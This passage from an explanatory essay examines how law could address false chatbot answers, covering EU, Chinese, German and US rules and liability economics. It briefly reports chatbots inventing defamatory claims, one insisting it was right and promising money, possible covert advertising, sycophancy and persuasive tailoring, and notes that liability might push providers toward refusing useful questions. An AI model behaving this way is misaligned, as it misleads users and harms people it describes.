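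The most promising precedent they found is a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology". Google's suggestions reflected what other users had searched for, and the company had never presented them as facts. The court nevertheless held that users expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name, and that Google was responsible because its own program had made the link. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot's answer. But the court required Google to act only after someone had reported a violation, and the case concerned a man's reputation. A wrong answer about pension tax damages nobody's reputation, and the user who receives it may never know there is anything to report.

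### What the proposed duty would require

The new duty would apply to providers of general-purpose and specialised models, and to commercial products built on them. Providers would have to bring their models closer to "ground truth", meaning reliable external sources, and draw on a variety of sources instead of repeating the most common statement. They would have to report to public institutions and civil society on how they do this. They would have to consult the people concerned on contentious subjects, and the public would have a say in how providers retrain their models.

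For the woman with the pension, a chatbot that met this duty would link its tax figures to the tax authority's pages and say that it could not find her old scheme's payment rules. If asked about immigration, it would set out the main positions, and the provider would have to disclose how it chose them.

Wachter and colleagues do not say how much careless speech a provider may leave in place, which authority would judge this, or what the penalty would be. A regulator would need all three before it could enforce the duty. Courts and regulators apply open-ended standards such as "reasonable care", but they can usually compare a defendant's conduct with decades of professional practice, and chatbot providers have built up only a few years of it.

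### What the EU's AI Act requires now

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains no general duty of truthfulness. Its rules for general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Providers must document how they built and tested a model, give information to companies that build on it, and respect copyright. Providers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations, which count as posing "systemic risk", must also test them for such risks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. In 2024, Wachter and colleagues thought that misinformation might come to count as a systemic risk but doubted that careless speech would.

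The Act's transparency rules require that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot and that providers mark AI-generated content. The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments passed that year gave certain providers of older systems until 2 December to mark their content. Knowing that a machine wrote an answer does not help a reader judge whether it is true.

The Act does set accuracy requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. General-purpose chatbots are not in this group by default. The 2026 amendments also postponed the requirements to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one of these standards, on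 quality management. Agreeing on a measurable standard of truthfulness for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject is likely to take even longer than agreeing on standards for systems with a single purpose.

The EU's ban on harmful manipulation and deception has been in force since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort a person's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A company that hid its commission and steered people into ruinous investments might break this rule. A chatbot that invented a pension rule would not break it, since nobody used a deceptive technique. Nor would one that slightly favoured a sponsor's equally good painkiller, because it would cause too little harm.

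### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. In 2024, Wachter and colleagues expected it not to cover companies like OpenAI, because it regulates services that carry or store other people's content, whereas a chatbot generates its own. That view is now partly out of date, because on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, which include assessing and reducing risks to, among other things, minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections.

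Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unsettled whether the law also covers the many conversations that never involve a web search. The Commission has left out part of a service before, when it designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging service. But the DSA also requires companies to assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one.

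The DSA could have a considerable effect even if it covers only search. OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits, publish a repository of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. But the DSA doesn't require a search engine to correct wrong answers. OpenAI could comply by showing that it has assessed the risk of bad health advice and taken sensible steps against it, even if some users still receive such advice.

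### The rule that personal data must be accurate

The closest thing to a duty of truth in current EU law concerns statements about people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase any errors. A person can demand a correction without proving that the error caused damage.

Several disputes over chatbots have tested this rule. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because its statements about people were not always accurate. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after giving people a way to have inaccurate information about them erased. The company said correcting such information was not technically possible at the time. In 2024 the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint in Austria because ChatGPT had given the wrong date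 of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date.

*Accuracy Paradox in Large Language Models* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes a more serious case from Norway, in which a man asked ChatGPT what it knew about him and it answered, falsely, that he had murdered his own children. noyb took the case to the Norwegian authority in 2025. By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web for people's names and no longer repeated the story.

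In these cases OpenAI mostly erased or blocked information or changed the product, rather than training the model to output the correct fact. That may be enough for a man falsely described as a murderer, who mainly wants the story to stop. It would not help someone who needs the right dose of a drug, and the GDPR does not cover drug doses anyway, because they are not personal data.

### China's accuracy requirement

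China has gone further on paper. In April 2023 its internet regulator published draft rules that required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect that August and requires only that providers serving the public take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make generated content more accurate and reliable. Wachter and colleagues also chose a duty to work toward accuracy rather than guarantee it.

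The same article of the Measures requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that endangers the state. A February 2024 technical document, which guides companies in assessing their own services, adds an accuracy test for sensitive uses such as medical information. Under this test, an answer is inaccurate if it seriously conflicts with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. The test may work for drug doses. On history or politics, however, mainstream understanding is the majority view, which Wachter and colleagues do not want chatbots to present as truth, and the Chinese government strongly influences what is mainstream.

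### The accuracy paradox

Even honest regulators in a free society might pursue the wrong goal. Li, Yi and Chen argue in a journal article (2026) that pursuing accuracy alone can make the harm worse. They call this the accuracy paradox and describe it at the level of outputs, individual users and society.

People check chatbot outputs less as errors become rarer. Li, Yi and Chen think that even one or two wrong answers in a thousand would be a serious problem in law or medicine, because users would not know which answers were wrong.

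Some arithmetic shows when this effect would outweigh the gain in accuracy. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong and $k$ the share of wrong answers that the reader catches. The share of answers that mislead the reader is then $e(1-k)$. Suppose that a provider cuts the error rate from $e_1$ to $e_2$ and that, in the worst case, the reader stops checking altogether. The reader is worse off only if

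$$e_2 > e_1(1-k_1), \quad\text{that is, if } k_1 > 1 - \frac{e_2}{e_1}.$$

If a chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 2% and a reader stops checking its answers as a result, the reader is worse off only if they used to catch more than 80% of the errors. A lawyer who used to look up every case the chatbot cited may well have caught that many, and might now submit an invented case to a court. A patient who could catch only one wrong dose in ten would have been misled by 9% of answers before and 2% afterwards. The paradox is weakest for answers that users cannot check, because those users had little checking to give up.

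This calculation assumes that the number and importance of questions stay fixed. But more accurate chatbots attract more questions, including serious ones that people used to take to a doctor or an adviser. If the patient asked more than four and a half times as many questions, the number of misleading answers would rise, although the number of good answers would rise by even more. Whether the patient gains then depends on how good the alternative to the chatbot was.

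Answers that are "not inaccurate" can still steer individual users. Li, Yi and Chen mention users who reported that ChatGPT recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination. Because the product and the link were real, an accuracy test could not show whether the recommendation was an error or an advertisement. The researchers also cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, tailored its arguments to the person it was debating and was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of cases. Sycophancy is a related problem, as is a model's tendency to give worse answers to badly written questions, which a test using only well-written questions would miss.

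This is a sound objection to any rule based only on accuracy. Such a rule could even reward guessing, as OpenAI's comparison of its two models showed.

Li, Yi and Chen fear that accurate chatbots will sort people into groups more precisely, narrow the range of opinion and weaken people's skills across society. They cite a study of 54 people at MIT, in which those who wrote essays with a language model showed less connected brain activity and felt less ownership of their work. In another experiment, with 293 writers, AI assistance made their stories more fluent but more alike.

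These studies are weak evidence for the paradox. They compared people who used AI with people who did not, so they cannot show what happens when a chatbot becomes more accurate. A fluent chatbot full of errors might make essays just as similar and writers just as passive. The concern about opinion is more closely tied to accuracy, because a provider that fears penalties for false statements has a reason to stay close to the majority view on disputed subjects.

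The paradox does not defeat the proposed duty, and Li, Yi and Chen do not claim that it does. They write that improving accuracy is desirable and want other safeguards alongside it, such as better signals of uncertainty. The duty Wachter and colleagues propose already includes several of these safeguards, since an answer can be careless without being false. But because of the paradox, a single accuracy score would be a poor measure of compliance. Regulators would do better to also test how often a chatbot is confidently wrong, whether its answer changes with the user's opinion, and how many errors users miss under realistic conditions.

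### Broad duty or rules for each sector

Another objection is that a duty covering every subject is too broad for the law to handle. In July 2023, New York University's Information Law Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, brought together 27 scholars and digital rights advocates to discuss language models. *Regulating Large Language Models* (Friedl and Nicholas, 2024) reports that participants were generally more interested in specific risks in particular sectors than in broad "truthfulness obligations". Rules that dictated which standards or sources define misinformation would probably face challenges under the First Amendment to the US Constitution and similar free speech protections elsewhere.

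One participant also argued that providers already have a commercial reason to make models more truthful, because business customers will pay for reliability. Another recalled that similar fears about Wikipedia and Google had never come true, and expected language models to become less disruptive as people learned their limits. Others replied that users may know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing where a particular chatbot is weak.

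Rules for each sector have a practical advantage over a general duty of truthfulness. A medicines regulator can compare an answer with approved drug labels and has experts who can interpret them. Nobody has an equivalent reference for the causes of a war or the merits of a tax cut. A rule about drug doses is also less likely than a general duty to be used against a government's critics.

Wachter and colleagues did not respond to the roundtable, but their article suggests how they would. The duty they propose regulates how a provider chooses its sources, expresses uncertainty and accounts for its choices. It does not name an official source of truth, and they insist that no single body, public or private, should decide what is true. They would probably add that sector rules miss the harm that worries them most, since no professional body is responsible for Scots grammar or the history of a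 small minority. As for the First Amendment, they write about EU law, under which governments can act in the public interest to restrict a company's freedom to do business. EU courts have upheld limits on wine advertising, for example, to protect public health.

This reply is only partly convincing. Someone must still decide whether a provider's sources are varied enough and which views on a contested subject should be included, and a government could abuse that power without declaring any statement false. In the United States, a requirement to present several viewpoints could also conflict with the First Amendment, because it would dictate what a company includes in its speech.

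The risk is smallest where the duty's requirements do not depend on an official view of the subject. An auditor can check whether a cited page exists and supports the sentence it accompanies. An auditor can also test whether a chatbot is right about nine times in ten when it claims to be 90% sure, as long as the test questions have settled answers. A legislature could require every provider to meet these standards and leave questions such as the correct dose of paracetamol to the medicines regulator. The requirement to represent a variety of views would remain the hardest part of the proposal to enforce, and the hardest to replace with sector rules.

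## The view that courts should make providers pay for false answers

If a false answer from a chatbot harms someone's finances or health, that person can sue, and a court decides whether the provider must pay. This liability applies after the harm, unlike a duty of truthfulness, which sets requirements in advance for how providers build chatbots. The legislature does not have to define truth for every subject, because each court case concerns one answer and one loss. Supporters also expect providers to take more care if errors cost them money.

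The effect of liability depends on which rule the court applies. Under negligence, also called fault-based liability, a provider pays for harm only if it took too little care. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists who study law generally want whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost to have a reason to do so. Sarel applies this principle to chatbots in *Restraining ChatGPT*, a 2023 law journal article.

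Suppose an answer has a 1% chance of causing a £500 loss, so the expected harm is £5. Checking the answer would cost the user £20 in time or professional fees, while the provider can halve the errors for £1 an answer. The total cost to society per answer is then £5 if nobody acts, £20 if the user checks, and £3.50 if the provider reduces the errors (£1 plus the remaining £2.50 of expected harm).

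Without liability, the provider has little reason to spend the £1. The benefit goes to users, who cannot see the improvement and so will not pay more for it.

Sarel is less sure that the law should protect the users themselves. Economists usually justify this kind of liability by the harm done to outsiders, who cannot bargain with the injurer. In Sarel's main example, a lawyer called Jack copies ChatGPT's wrong account of American property law into a court brief. Jack's client is an outsider to the deal between Jack and OpenAI, but Jack is a party to it because he accepted OpenAI's terms of service. In June 2023 those terms excluded liability and made users responsible for claims that other people brought against the company.

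This argument works only if Jack knew what he was accepting, and buyers of credence goods usually do not. Sarel accepts that such gaps in knowledge can justify some government intervention but does not think they make a clear case for liability. The £1 improvement suggests that they can make such a case, since neither the contract nor the market would produce it.

### How negligence and strict liability change behaviour

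Suppose for now that everyone who loses £500 sues. Strict liability and negligence then both make the improvement worthwhile for the provider. Under strict liability, a provider pays £5 an answer on average if it does nothing and £3.50 if it makes the improvement. Under negligence, the court would compare the £1 cost with the £2.50 saving and find the provider careless if it did nothing. The provider would then pay £5, compared with only the £1 if it had made the improvement.

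To judge negligence, a court has to know what an improvement would have cost and how many errors it would have prevented, and the provider knows this far better than any judge. Under strict liability, the court can leave that calculation to the provider. But a court that never examines how much care providers take will never learn what good care looks like.

Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity a company takes on. Sarel imagines a developer who could launch a second algorithm that would earn $1,000, cost $100 in precautions and still cause $2,000 in expected harm. Under negligence, the developer takes the precautions, launches the algorithm and keeps $900, while the victims bear the $2,000 in harm. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for that harm and would lose $1,100, so the developer doesn't launch it.

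For a chatbot, the activity is answering questions. Under negligence, a provider that has taken reasonable care could answer any number of drug questions without paying for the errors that remain. Strict liability would make it consider whether each kind of answer is worth the risk. But a provider receives only part of the benefit of its answers, especially if the chatbot is free, so it might refuse questions even when answering them would do more good than harm (a later section examines the evidence on this).

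The rules can also differ in whether they encourage a provider to look for errors. If a court judges care by what the provider already knew, the provider may prefer not to test its chatbot on pensions. Strict liability removes this incentive because the provider owes the same damages whether or not it knew about the error. A negligence rule can do the same if the court considers what the provider would have found by testing properly.

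Negligence has an advantage when victims can protect themselves. Someone who will be fully compensated for any loss has no reason to check an answer. This does no harm if checking is impossible, but it leads to avoidable losses if checking is easy. Jack could have looked up the property rule. In a real case in 2023, a US judge fined two lawyers $5,000 after they filed a brief with invented cases from ChatGPT.

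Strict liability can allow for this by reducing or refusing compensation to careless victims. Suppose a $1,000 loss would have been $800 if the victim had spent $50 on precautions. A court could award nothing, or only the $800 that the victim could not have avoided. Either rule would give Jack a reason to look things up. The user in the first example would keep the full claim, because nobody should spend £20 to avoid £5 of expected harm.

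### When nobody traces the harm

If only one harm in ten is traced to the provider, the improvement saves it £0.25 an answer under strict liability instead of £2.50, so the provider will no longer spend the £1. The table shows the provider's average cost per answer.

| Rule | Share of harms traced | Provider does nothing | Provider halves the errors | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | – | £0 | £1.00 | Do nothing |
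| Negligence | All | £5.00 | £1.00 | Halve the errors |
| Strict liability | All | £5.00 | £3.50 | Halve the errors |
| Negligence | One in ten | £0.50 | £1.00 | Do nothing |
| Strict liability | One in ten | £0.50 | £1.25 | Do nothing |

More generally, let $s$ be the share of harms that victims trace to the provider and successfully claim for. Under strict liability the improvement pays if

$$5s > 1 + 2.5s, \quad\text{that is, if } s > 0.4.$$

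Under negligence, taking care saves the provider money if $5s > 1$, or $s > 0.2$, because a careful provider escapes liability altogether. Negligence therefore seems to work better when victims trace few harms, but it may not in practice, because victims must also prove carelessness, which makes them less likely to win and lowers $s$.

Sarel reaches a similar conclusion using four criteria that the legal economist Steven Shavell proposed for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could afford to pay, whether victims would sue and which system is cheaper to run. Three of these favour liability. Providers know their models better than regulators do, large providers can usually pay, and courts deal only with cases in which somebody complains. Whether victims would sue is doubtful, because they rarely do so if many people each lose a little,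 if the harm takes years to appear or if its cause is unclear.

A woman who pays too much tax on her pension because of a false chatbot answer may never learn of the mistake. If she finds out years later, the provider will have replaced the model. Her saved conversation would prove what the chatbot told her, but not why the model gave that answer or whether the provider could have prevented it.

Courts could in theory make up for claims that are never brought by awarding more to the victims who do sue. If one harm in ten is traced, a £500 loss would have to bring £5,000 in damages for the provider to face the full cost of its errors. German courts do not award damages of this kind, and American courts generally reserve them for serious misconduct. Group lawsuits make small claims affordable, but they still depend on somebody noticing the error.

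Another option is to separate what the provider pays from what the victim receives. Shavell has proposed that the makers of self-driving cars pay damages to the state, partly so that victims still have a reason to be careful. Sarel points out that a fine proportional to the harm works in much the same way. A regulator could set such a fine without identifying a victim, by testing a sample of answers and estimating the error rate and the typical loss. If it charged the provider £5 an answer, or £2.50 once the provider had halved its errors, the provider would spend the £1 needed to halve them. The regulator would not need to know how the improvement worked or what it cost, but it would need a good estimate of the losses, which are hard to measure.

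### Four lawsuits over false answers

In May 2026 the Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. Two related publishing companies had found that a summary appeared when users searched for the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary said the business was known for dubious practices, described subscription traps and changes of name, and advised customers not to pay unjustified demands. It had confused the companies with others, and the first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

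The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

The court's central finding was that the AI summary was Google's own statement. Ordinary search results point to what other people have written, so German courts hold a search engine responsible only after someone reports an obvious violation. The summary had its own wording and structure, and it connected the publishers with certain companies, which none of the linked pages did. The court also distinguished the 2013 autocomplete case because the summary answered a question instead of suggesting one, as autocomplete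 does.

The order is a preliminary injunction from a court of first instance, and it awards no damages. Google announced in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Reuters). The company said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that the overwhelming majority of its summaries were accurate.

Other German courts have taken both sides. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees a common direction in rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamburg case concerned a false statement by a chatbot. The Hamm ruling can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle part of the question for the whole country. But four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand the results as summaries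 of other people's websites. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds this reasoning closer to how search works. The reasoning is weaker when a summary makes a claim that none of those websites contains.

The American case *Walters v. OpenAI* arose after a journalist asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit by a gun rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the organisation, and Walters sued for defamation. The ABA Journal reported that a state judge in Georgia dismissed the claim on 19 May 2025 because OpenAI had been neither negligent nor guilty of "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility that it is. A trial court's decision does not bind other American courts.

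In June 2025 a Chinese user asked a chatbot about a university campus for a sibling's application and got false information. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service. The court dismissed the claim around the end of 2025, reasoning that a chatbot is not a legal person and that the company had not authorised it to make promises. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reports that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

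In a second Chinese case, by contrast, a court found the search company Baidu liable for defamation and ordered an apology after its AI answer feature falsely stated that a lawyer had a criminal conviction, according to OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026). The OECD entry is a brief AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence of the court's reasoning. It also reports that an AI search platform that displayed links to pirated television programmes was not held liable, because it acted promptly and had no intent to infringe.

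### What the courts decided about warnings

Google argued in Munich that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court agreed that users could check, but not that this freed Google from responsibility. It compared the summary with a newspaper headline. A publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article corrects it. The summary was complete in itself and carried no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to read every linked page.

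The judgment does not settle what would happen if Google displayed a clear warning. The headline comparison suggests that a small notice would not be enough. A warning would also do little to help the publishers, because a potential customer who reads "AI can make mistakes" below an accusation of fraud may still shop elsewhere.

Warnings counted for much more in Georgia. OpenAI had argued in its defense that ChatGPT's output is "probabilistic" and can hardly count as a statement of fact, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. The judge relied on what had happened in the conversation. The journalist had seen the disclaimers, had material about the real lawsuit and soon established that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

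The Hangzhou court treated warnings as part of the care a provider owes. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the company had met its duty by using accuracy measures common in the industry and reminding users that its answers might be wrong.

A general warning is useful to a journalist who has the court papers, or to an applicant who can open the university's website. It is much less useful to the person who asked about paracetamol. It appears beside both good and bad answers, so readers cannot use it to work out which ones to check. A court that accepts the warning as a complete defence leaves prevention to the user, for whom it costs £20.

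### What they decided about fault

The Munich ruling did not depend on fault, because German law allows a person to stop an unlawful interference without proving that anyone was careless. A claim for damages would normally require intent or negligence. The ruling is therefore a smaller step towards strict liability than it first appears.

The judgment also leaves some doubt about when Google's responsibility begins. The judges thought that a duty to check a particular statement might arise only after a complaint, but they did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained. They rejected Google's view that it need act only on obvious violations, because Google can compare its summary with the linked pages without contacting anyone. Otherwise the publishers would have had no effective remedy, as they could not sue the websites over a claim the websites never made. Grünecker expects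 this part of the judgment to affect companies more than the finding that the summary was Google's own. But a duty that starts with a complaint would not address errors that nobody notices.

In Georgia, Walters argued in effect that OpenAI was negligent because it released a chatbot it knew would make mistakes. The judge replied that accepting this argument would amount to strict liability. Walters had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently, and OpenAI had evidence of its efforts to reduce errors.

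The Hangzhou court classified the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the judges worried strict liability could hold back innovation.

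Judging care by what is common in the industry has a serious weakness. If no provider makes the £1 improvement, none is at fault for leaving it out. In 1932, an American appeals court decided a case about barges that had sunk in a storm. The tugboats towing them had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugboat owners responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court that followed Hand would ask what the improvement costs and how much harm it prevents.

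### What they decided about proof of harm

The Munich publishers had to show that the summary had appeared, that its central claims were false and that these claims damaged their standing as a business. They did not have to prove that they had lost any customers. A sworn statement that they had no connection with the other companies was enough at this preliminary stage. Google pointed to bad customer reviews, but these did not support the claims about the connection or subscription traps.

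Walters and the Hangzhou user both failed on this point. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss and had never asked OpenAI for a correction. The Hangzhou user discovered the mistake in time, and the court found no demonstrable harm.

The publishers and the Chinese lawyer, who won an order to stop and an apology, were the subjects of false answers. They had a reputation to protect and a reason to look up their own names. A user who believes a false answer is in a worse position, because they have no loss to claim for if they notice the error early and won't sue if they never notice it.

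Users can win compensation if later events reveal that a chatbot's answer was false. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a ticket to attend his grandmother's funeral and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's rules did not allow this, and it refused the refund. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that another page of its website gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the site to trust. Moffatt discovered the error because the company that gave the wrong answer also rejected his claim, but wrong answers about tax or medicine are seldom revealed so clearly.

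### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, people in the EU should find it easier to claim for some of these losses. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after that date. It imposes strict liability for defective products and expressly includes software and AI systems. The 1985 directive it replaces was written with physical goods in mind, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software.

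The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. The new directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows they are likely. The company can try to disprove the presumption.

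The 2022 proposal exempted companies from liability for defects that probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Sarel worried that the provider of a constantly changing chatbot might almost always qualify. The final text largely closes this gap, because a company cannot use the exemption if the defect comes from software, updates or related services under its control. The company can still argue that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes that defence.

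A company cannot exclude this liability in its terms of service. Warnings affect how much safety the public can expect, but according to the directive's preamble, a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe. This is stricter than the approach in Georgia or Hangzhou. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault.

The directive covers only certain losses:

| Loss | Covered? |
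|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Damage to mental health | Yes, if medically recognised |
| Damage to property | Yes, except to the defective product itself and to property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless used for professional purposes |
| Purely financial loss, such as extra tax or a bad investment | No |
| Damage to reputation | No |

A person injured by a wrong painkiller dose might therefore have a claim under the directive. The woman who loses several thousand pounds on her pension lives in England, where the directive does not apply, but a saver in Dublin with the same loss would have no claim under it either. Most false answers about law, money and politics are outside its scope because they injure nobody physically.

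Even the painkiller claim is uncertain, because the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper. A health column advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in its content and not in the paper as a physical object.

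A provider could defend a chatbot's wrong dose by comparing it to the error in the horseradish column. An injured user could reply that software produced the answer, that software now counts as a product, and that a medical chatbot that gives dangerous doses lacks the safety people can expect. The user's argument seems stronger, because the column's error had nothing to do with how the newspaper worked, whereas a chatbot's main function is to produce answers. Until the courts decide, it will remain unclear how much the directive helps people harmed by false answers.

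### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, partly to help with losses that product liability does not cover. It would have let each country decide which losses, including financial ones, people could claim for. It would have kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove.

Courts could have ordered the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, and presumed that it had breached its duty of care if it refused. Once a claimant had established fault, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the harmful output. Sarel thought these presumptions would have the useful side effect of encouraging companies to keep good records, since they might one day have to disprove their fault.

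However, the proposal suited chatbots badly. It would have helped victims of high-risk systems most, and these do not normally include general-purpose chatbots. For other systems, a court would have presumed the causal link only if the claimant would otherwise have found it excessively difficult to prove. Sarel objected that the best rule depends less on the level of risk than on whether the victim can also take precautions. A user may be just as unable to do so with a "low-risk" chatbot that explains pension rules.

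In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. People who lose money through a false answer must therefore rely on national law, which varies. German law, for example, generally does not compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness unless there was a contract or whoever caused the loss broke a law meant to protect the victim. A paying subscriber may have a better claim than someone who uses the free version.

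### Whether US platform immunity covers chatbots

In the United States, a provider might try to avoid such claims by invoking Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. This law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a defamatory review, for example, the victim can sue the user but generally not the website.

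Section 230's immunity does not cover a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information, which seems to describe a chatbot's provider. The user supplies a question and the training text supplies the patterns, but nobody else wrote the sentence that accused Walters of embezzlement. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law as members of Congress, have said that it does not protect generative AI. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested, during a 2023 hearing about YouTube's recommendations, that AI-generated text goes beyond what the law protects, although neither his view nor theirs binds a court.

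Providers have a better argument for immunity when the chatbot repeats what someone else wrote. An exact quotation from a web page, with a link, resembles an ordinary search result. A close summary is harder to classify, and the argument is weakest when a claim appears on none of the linked pages. The Munich court drew roughly this distinction under German law. Immunity would therefore be most likely to protect providers when a chatbot passes on planted content, and least likely when the model invents something. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in the Walters case, so the judge did not have to decide whether it applied.

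Even if providers had no immunity, a user who followed bad advice would still need a legal basis for a claim. American courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by two people who needed liver transplants after consulting the book and eating wild mushrooms they had picked. The court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to investigate their accuracy. It was partly concerned about free speech, which chatbot providers can also raise as a defence.

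A publisher who prints someone else's book has a better excuse for its errors than a provider whose own system writes the answer. The provider chose how to train the system, can measure how often its answers about mushrooms are wrong, and can change it after the first accident. An American court would therefore have good grounds to treat a chatbot differently from a book, but an injured user would have to persuade it to do so.

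## The view that medical, legal and financial answers should follow professional rules

The publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia had no duty to check its facts, but a doctor who told a patient that the same mushrooms were safe would have had one. The doctor would also have needed a licence and answered to a medical board. Governments and professions created these rules long before chatbots, partly because patients could not judge medical advice. Smakman, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, notes in *AI assistants* (2024) that fields such as law and mental health care spent decades developing norms to prevent disasters and compensate victims.

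Supporters of professional rules argue that a chatbot that gives the same kind of advice as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser should have similar duties. Unlike a general duty of truthfulness, these rules could draw on each profession's working understanding of what makes advice good.

### How the rules protect a client who cannot check

Under licensing, examiners who know the subject test an adviser before any client arrives, so the client only has to find the adviser's name on a register. A regulator can later suspend the licence even if no client has complained. Licensing is hard to apply to chatbots, however. Language models have been passing medical exams since 2023, but a good result is weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a person. A person who passed would be unlikely to approve an unsafe dose, such as 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, but a model might. Providers also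 replace their models every few months.

A duty of competence requires advisers to do what a reasonable member of their profession would do. Walters had no such established standard to hold OpenAI to. A pharmacist's standard would make the paracetamol case easy to decide, since any competent pharmacist knows the limit on a single dose. A pension adviser's standard would require a chatbot to ask for facts that users leave out, such as when they plan to stop working.

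Professional insurance compensates clients when the adviser cannot pay. Law firms in England must carry at least £2 million of cover. The largest chatbot providers could pay most claims themselves, but a three-person start-up that sells tenancy advice through another company's model could not. Insurers also ask how a firm works before they insure it, and they can charge careless firms more.

Complaints bodies are cheaper to use than courts. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service charges consumers nothing and can make binding awards against financial firms. But a complaint, like a lawsuit, depends on somebody noticing that the advice was bad. Professional rules have an advantage over liability alone because licensing, rules on conflicts of interest and inspections of an adviser's files apply even when nobody has noticed a problem.

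### The duty of loyalty

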